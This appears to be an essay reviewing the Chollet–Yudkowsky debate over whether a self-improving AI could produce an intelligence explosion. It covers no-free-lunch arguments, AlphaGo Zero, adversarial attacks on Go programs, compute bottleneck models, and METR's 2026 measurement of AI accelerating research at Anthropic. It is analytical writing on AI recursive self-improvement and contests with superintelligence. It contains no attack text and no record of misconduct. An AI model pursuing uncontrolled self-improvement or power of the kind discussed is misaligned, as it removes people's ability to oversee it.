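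Readers solved the puzzle in two days. One found that the file made sense when read as numbers in the standard 64-bit format. Others noticed that many came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15, and that some were half of an earlier number. The winner's short program reproduced the file exactly. The organiser took this as some evidence for the power of intelligence, but regretted making the test so easy, because aliens would not use our number format. The file also contained every step of the process, while a real observer gets a few measurements of something much larger.

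Other work suggests that the first stage of the story, finding the shape of the message, is realistic. The mock message in *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* was 1,902,341 bits long (7 × 359 × 757) and contained seven black-and-white pictures. One solver decoded it in a few hours. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) reports on a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could recover the number and size of the message's dimensions.

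The sequel to the LessWrong contest, *Challenge*, was meant to be much harder. The hidden program is about as short as the first one and uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Its author wrote that they would be "shocked" if anyone solved it. Cryptographic random-number generators are an extreme case. They can also be short programs, but cryptographers design them so that nobody can work back from the output with any practical amount of computing.

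Solomonoff induction would crack all of these files because it would try every program, which no physically possible mind could do. So the theoretical limit on what data contain is a poor guide to what such a mind could learn from them. A superintelligence would surely do better than a forum of volunteers. How much better depends on whether the patterns that matter in nature are more like the first file or the second, and we can't tell which from the story.

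### Is any method general?

Chollet objects to an earlier step in the theory. He uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a general problem-solver could not exist. Three coin flips show why no method beats chance across all possible problems. There are eight possible sequences, and any rule for guessing the third flip from the first two is right in exactly four of them. If every sequence is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row give no reason to expect another. Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, such as being an octopus or being human.

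In his reply on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky accepts the no free lunch theorem but argues that it doesn't matter, because not every sequence is equally likely in our world. For example, an electron measured on the Moon has the same charge as one measured on Earth. In an orderly universe, some methods work far more widely than others, and he ranks four of them by how they predict the flips of a coin that may be biased.

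The narrowest predictor always assigns heads a 73 per cent chance. It works perfectly for a coin with that bias but is useless for one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a coin's bias from past flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads next at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). The estimate starts at one half. After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6, whereas the observed frequency would give zero. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the estimate gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. If the coin is fair, the rule's predictions are only slightly worse than if fairness had been assumed from the start.

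A person can also notice order. Shown HTTHTTHTTHTT, anyone would expect heads next, while Laplace's rule sees only four heads and eight tails.

Solomonoff induction halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of its length, and it can learn any pattern whose program is much shorter than the data. For example, the binary digits of pi look random to a person, but a short program generates them.

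| Method | Chance of heads after HTTHTTHTTHTT | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 73% | Nothing |
| Laplace's rule | 36% | How often heads comes up |
| A person | Nearly 100% | Simple patterns in the order |
| Solomonoff induction | Nearly 100% | Anything a short enough program generates |

This is a good answer to the theorem, because Chollet needs generality to be impossible in our universe, and the theorem concerns an average over universes that are mostly noise. The Solomonoff inductor at the top of the ladder helps Yudkowsky less, since nobody can build one and the ranking doesn't show how far above us a real machine could get. Real minds also may not fit on a single ladder. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI systems are likely to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Yudkowsky's claim is compatible with this, since he claims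 only a rough ordering between widely separated steps.

### The octopus and the feral child

Chollet also argues from biology that a mind needs a particular body and upbringing, so nobody can make it arbitrarily intelligent by improving the brain alone. He doubts that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, because it comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands and a head that turns. He adds that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later.

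Yudkowsky says the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess of 73 per cent, unable to learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That also starts at 73 per cent, but a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time would bring the estimate down to about 13 per cent, and more flips would bring it closer to 7. Either way, he expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly planes, or use Keras, Chollet's own software, to train a program to steer it.

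Yudkowsky compares the culture that feral children lack to light. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, yet genes probably supply much of its design. Evolution relies on whatever the environment always provides. He thinks that if a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in darkness, we would have evolved to develop sight without light. Human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so we can't infer from their need for company how much of their intelligence comes from it.

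Both answers lead to the same reply, that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus body. This reply blocks Chollet's inference but doesn't settle how much experience is needed, and some skills may need a very large amount. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they can do so in months because machines process text so much faster than people. Yudkowsky's argument depends more on the time needed than on the amount of experience. Faster processing helps much less when the experience has to come from slow events in the physical world.

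### Mathematics, particle physics and proteins

Yudkowsky takes up that problem in his 2013 paper by comparing fields of science. Theoretical mathematics, he writes, is limited only by how fast people think. Particle physics has to wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that if a laboratory shuts at night so its staff can sleep, it must be limited more by brains than by instruments. Most laboratories do shut, while at an accelerator every minute of machine time is booked.

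Where progress is limited by thinking, speed could matter enormously. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would have about a trillion remarks. An ordinary 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day. These steps are much simpler than remarks, so the comparison shows how many sequential steps a computer can take in a day, not how much insight it can produce.

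Yudkowsky accepts that experiments could hold a fast mind back. It would work on better instruments, but those take longer to build than software takes to rewrite, so they could slow its progress as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. He also notes that a learner who can ask its own questions may learn at a very different rate from one who only sees answers to other people's. That supports the physicist's point about the apple, since an experimenter chooses which bits to receive. Yudkowsky replies that a modern superintelligence would start with vast stores of data and with laboratories that already make proteins to order. He concedes that it would take longer if it started in the thirteenth century.

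The 2007 essay for MIRI offers a way to check this division between fields, because it lists things that intelligence might deliver, including cures for cancer and ageing and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

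Nobody had to build an instrument or wait for an experiment to find the proof, as Yudkowsky's account of mathematics would lead us to expect. The proof is strong evidence that more thinking can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for over 160 years. Chollet could reply that the proof owes a lot to civilisation. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports one number theorist's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and describes months of expert guidance. But mathematicians had the same 50 years of number theory and had not found a proof. Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI, another AI company, released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

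A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was a famous unsolved problem. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that if a mind could solve this problem by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) was likely to follow "very soon thereafter". In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Researchers have since also used AI to design new proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for both advances. Six years after AlphaFold's success, nobody has built the molecular factories Yudkowsky had in mind, and we still lack general cures for cancer and ageing.

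AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, so its success depended on a great deal of apparatus as well as thought. Its predictions also leave much unknown about how a new molecule will behave in a living body, which takes experiments and trials to find out. Yudkowsky can fairly say that he was imagining a general mind that would plan the next steps itself, whereas AlphaFold only predicts structures, so his forecast about such a mind is still untested. But he presented structure prediction as an especially clear path from thinking to physical power, and most of the hard steps on that path turned out to come after the structure is predicted.

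## Evidence from game-playing programs and records of growth

Board games require no slow laboratory work, so they show what a machine can do when it is limited only by its thinking. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, 2017).

### AlphaGo Zero and Kasparov's game

DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go and no human games to copy. Its neural network estimates, for a given position, which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses those estimates to examine several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's choices and the game's final result more accurately, which makes the next search stronger. Starting from random moves, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three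 days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

In his reply on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky uses this result against a premise he thinks Chollet needs, that once civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. People had studied Go for many centuries, with schools, books and professional players, and the program overtook all of it in three days. So neither the best human nor humanity's accumulated knowledge sets an upper limit on performance. Deep Blue had already shown this for chess. Yudkowsky writes that if designing an AI is different from winning at chess, Chollet needs to explain how.

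One difference is that Go is very easy for a computer to practise, because the rules never change and the computer can tell at once who has won. Yudkowsky points out that humanity also learned without an outside teacher, by "a certain sort of self-play", but we practised in the physical world, which took tens of thousands of years. Mathematics with a proof checker is much closer to Go, and AI research lies somewhere between Go and learning in the physical world. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, while biology may depend on slower and costlier feedback.

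Yudkowsky's other example is Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against "the World", more than 50,000 people who discussed the position on a forum and voted on each move, with four chess masters advising them. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly, because people can convey so little information to each other through speech, and that a machine wouldn't need the brainpower of a thousand people to outdo a thousand people.

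Yudkowsky concedes in his 2013 paper that Kasparov was reading the other side's forum during the game, but leaves this out of his 2017 reply. Kasparov could therefore follow his opponents' plans while they couldn't follow his, which weakens Yudkowsky's case considerably. Voting is also a poor way to pool talent, since thousands of weak players can outvote a few strong ones. Scientists mostly divide the work instead. The game is fair evidence that a crowd can lose to one strong mind on a task that can't be split into parts, but people do split the work of designing an AI.

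### From winning games to power

Superhuman Go programs can have weaknesses that much weaker players can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, a leading Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although a human amateur could beat the attacker. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until too late. Human players learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help. A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

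These results show that a mind can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes no competent person would make. They are less reassuring about a contest with a superintelligence, because the attacker found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against a copy that never changed. People would be unlikely to get that much practice against a superintelligence that was also learning about them.

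The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that games are good evidence about power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate intelligence from power. They argue that humans have become vastly more powerful over the last few thousand years because of better technology, with much the same brains, and that AI is one more technology for them to use. They think chess is unusual in how far performance can exceed human ability. In many real tasks, they argue, chance limits everyone, so trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

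In October 2025, the evidence on forecasting was still compatible with this prediction. The best human forecasters led the models on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting contest, though its organisers projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026. Catching up wouldn't refute the prediction, which only rules out a clear lead. The evidence on persuasion looks worse for it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a human or a model tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. The model succeeded more often, even when the answer was wrong and cost the quiz-taker money. This is only a partial test, because the human persuaders, though they earned bonuses, were not trained professionals, and a quiz answer matters much less than a vote or a career.

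### Linear science, exponential economies

Chollet's argument about growth starts with science, which he regards as the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI. He writes that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics advances little faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades. He attributes this to bottlenecks, such as the longer training and narrower specialization that researchers need as knowledge grows. He even claims that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially.

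Yudkowsky replies that a glance at world GDP refutes this. An economy that grows 3 per cent a year is about 19 times larger after a century. To grow that much, every necessary input must have either kept up or become less important, because people look for ways around shortages. Otherwise, he writes, the economy would have run out of wheat in 1200. He broadly accepts that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blames "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and wouldn't expect a single unified agent to have that problem.

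GDP growth refutes Chollet's general claim, but GDP is a poor measure of problem-solving because it also rises when there are more people and machines. Some of the disagreement is about units. If a chip's performance doubles every two years, its progress is exponential when measured in operations per second and linear when measured in doublings. Nobody knows which kind of measure is right for physics or intelligence.

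The philosopher David Thorstad puts the case against an explosion more carefully in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. Good ideas get harder to find, some part of any process will resist improvement, and energy and materials set physical limits. Exponential growth in hardware has also often produced only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as chess. One of his examples is computer chips, where keeping up the usual rate of doubling in density takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky's complaint about bureaucracies doesn't explain this very well, because chip companies compete fiercely and have strong reasons to be efficient.

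The chip figures are less discouraging than they sound, though. The research workforce grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of researchers. If denser chips could have done the research themselves, they would have supplied new researchers faster than the problems got harder. They couldn't, and Thorstad can fairly answer that density isn't intelligence. But the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself imply that a self-improving process must fade.

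Robin Hanson objects for a different reason. He expects progress to come from many small improvements that firms make separately and then sell or copy, so the gains would spread across an economy and no single machine would gain a large lead. His objection is more about who ends up with the power than about how fast the total gains grow.

### What the slowest part allows

Yudkowsky guesses that if the minds of AI researchers ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times faster. As an illustration, suppose that a fixed share of the work cannot speed up and the rest speeds up 1,000 times. For progress to be 50 times faster, the fixed share must be about 1.9 per cent, because 1 ÷ (0.019 + 0.981/1,000) is about 50. If it were 20 per cent, progress would be only about 5 times faster, even with infinitely fast researchers.

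A share as small as 1.9 per cent seems unlikely for people who spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky's guess makes more sense if the researchers change how they work, and he says they would run less ambitious experiments that finish sooner. His guess therefore depends on how far clever thinking can replace computing power (compute).

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how readily companies swap one input for another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, thinking can substitute for compute, and an explosion driven by software alone is at least possible. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress, unless ideas somehow get easier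 to find as research advances.

Whitfill and Wu's first model counted raw compute and gave an estimate of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought much more of it per employee. The second model counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest AI models. Those experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew, and the estimate came out at about zero. Taken literally, that estimate means a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. The data can't settle which model is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training.

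Other researchers have asked how quickly the problems get harder, using a number called *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Like k, *r* has a threshold at 1. When AI does all the research, more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

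Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

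All of these results depend on past data that may overstate *r*. Davidson (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A new algorithm might save only 10 per cent in a small training run but make a huge run four times as efficient. Companies have been increasing their compute, so some apparent software progress comes from larger runs and would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check this.

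### Measurements from inside a company

The best direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

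Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many test scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks that perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration is due to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly measure well-specified tasks. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central points. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,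 but the public version also omits that part of the analysis.

Even with these doubts, the finding is evidence against Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. If he were right, adding a lot of machine thinking should have changed very little. But he was right that other things hold progress back. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

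Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work to double each year's AI progress. Larger training runs supply part of that progress, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If thinking and compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of the amount of thinking, and researchers need a speed-up of four to nine times. Problems also get harder as the easy ideas run out, which raises her rough estimate to ten times.

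Her square-root rule and the fixed-share rule can give the same result for today but completely different results for a much faster mind. If a tenfold speed-up in thinking makes algorithms improve about three times as fast, the fixed-share rule implies that about 26 per cent of the work can't speed up.

| Speed-up in thinking | Gain if 26% of the work can't speed up | Gain under the square-root rule |
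|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 times | 32 times |

Under the square-root rule, the gain from a thousandfold speed-up is not far from Yudkowsky's guess of 50. Chollet would be nearly right if the fixed-share rule held, because almost all of the benefit would already have arrived. We can't determine which rule holds from a single measurement of today's pace.

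For the same reason, a faster pace doesn't show that k is above 1. Suppose people contribute one unit of improvement a month, and each unit leads to another half a unit through better tools. Then k is 0.5, and the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.5), or two units a month. The pace doubles and stays there, just as the neutron count in Fermi's pile levelled off while k was below 1. If k were above 1, progress would keep accelerating without extra people, money or chips. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

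Compute is the hardest of these to rule out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This supports Yudkowsky's old point that better software can bring large gains without a new chip factory. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find those algorithms.

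### Stall or breakthrough

In 2013 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to get stuck or to break through quickly. He reasoned that steady, moderate improvement over a long period would require k to stay very close to 1, and that nothing in particular would keep it there.

So far the record looks like neither outcome. AI systems have contributed more and more to their own development, and as a result, by METR's figures, the pace of progress roughly doubled in about a year. That resembles the gradual acceleration that Yudkowsky called "combustion" and attributed to Hanson. Several companies are also advancing at once, which fits Hanson's picture. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers, which suggests that such gains spread easily.

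Yudkowsky can answer that his forecast concerned a system that improves itself, and that people still do essential parts of this work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. While people remain involved, they keep the rounds long and supply much of the improvement, so k can rise slowly towards 1 from below. The forecast about what happens once k passes 1 is still untested. But the 2013 scenario began with a single machine that had just learned to improve itself, and it left out the years in which AI would speed up research while people still directed it.
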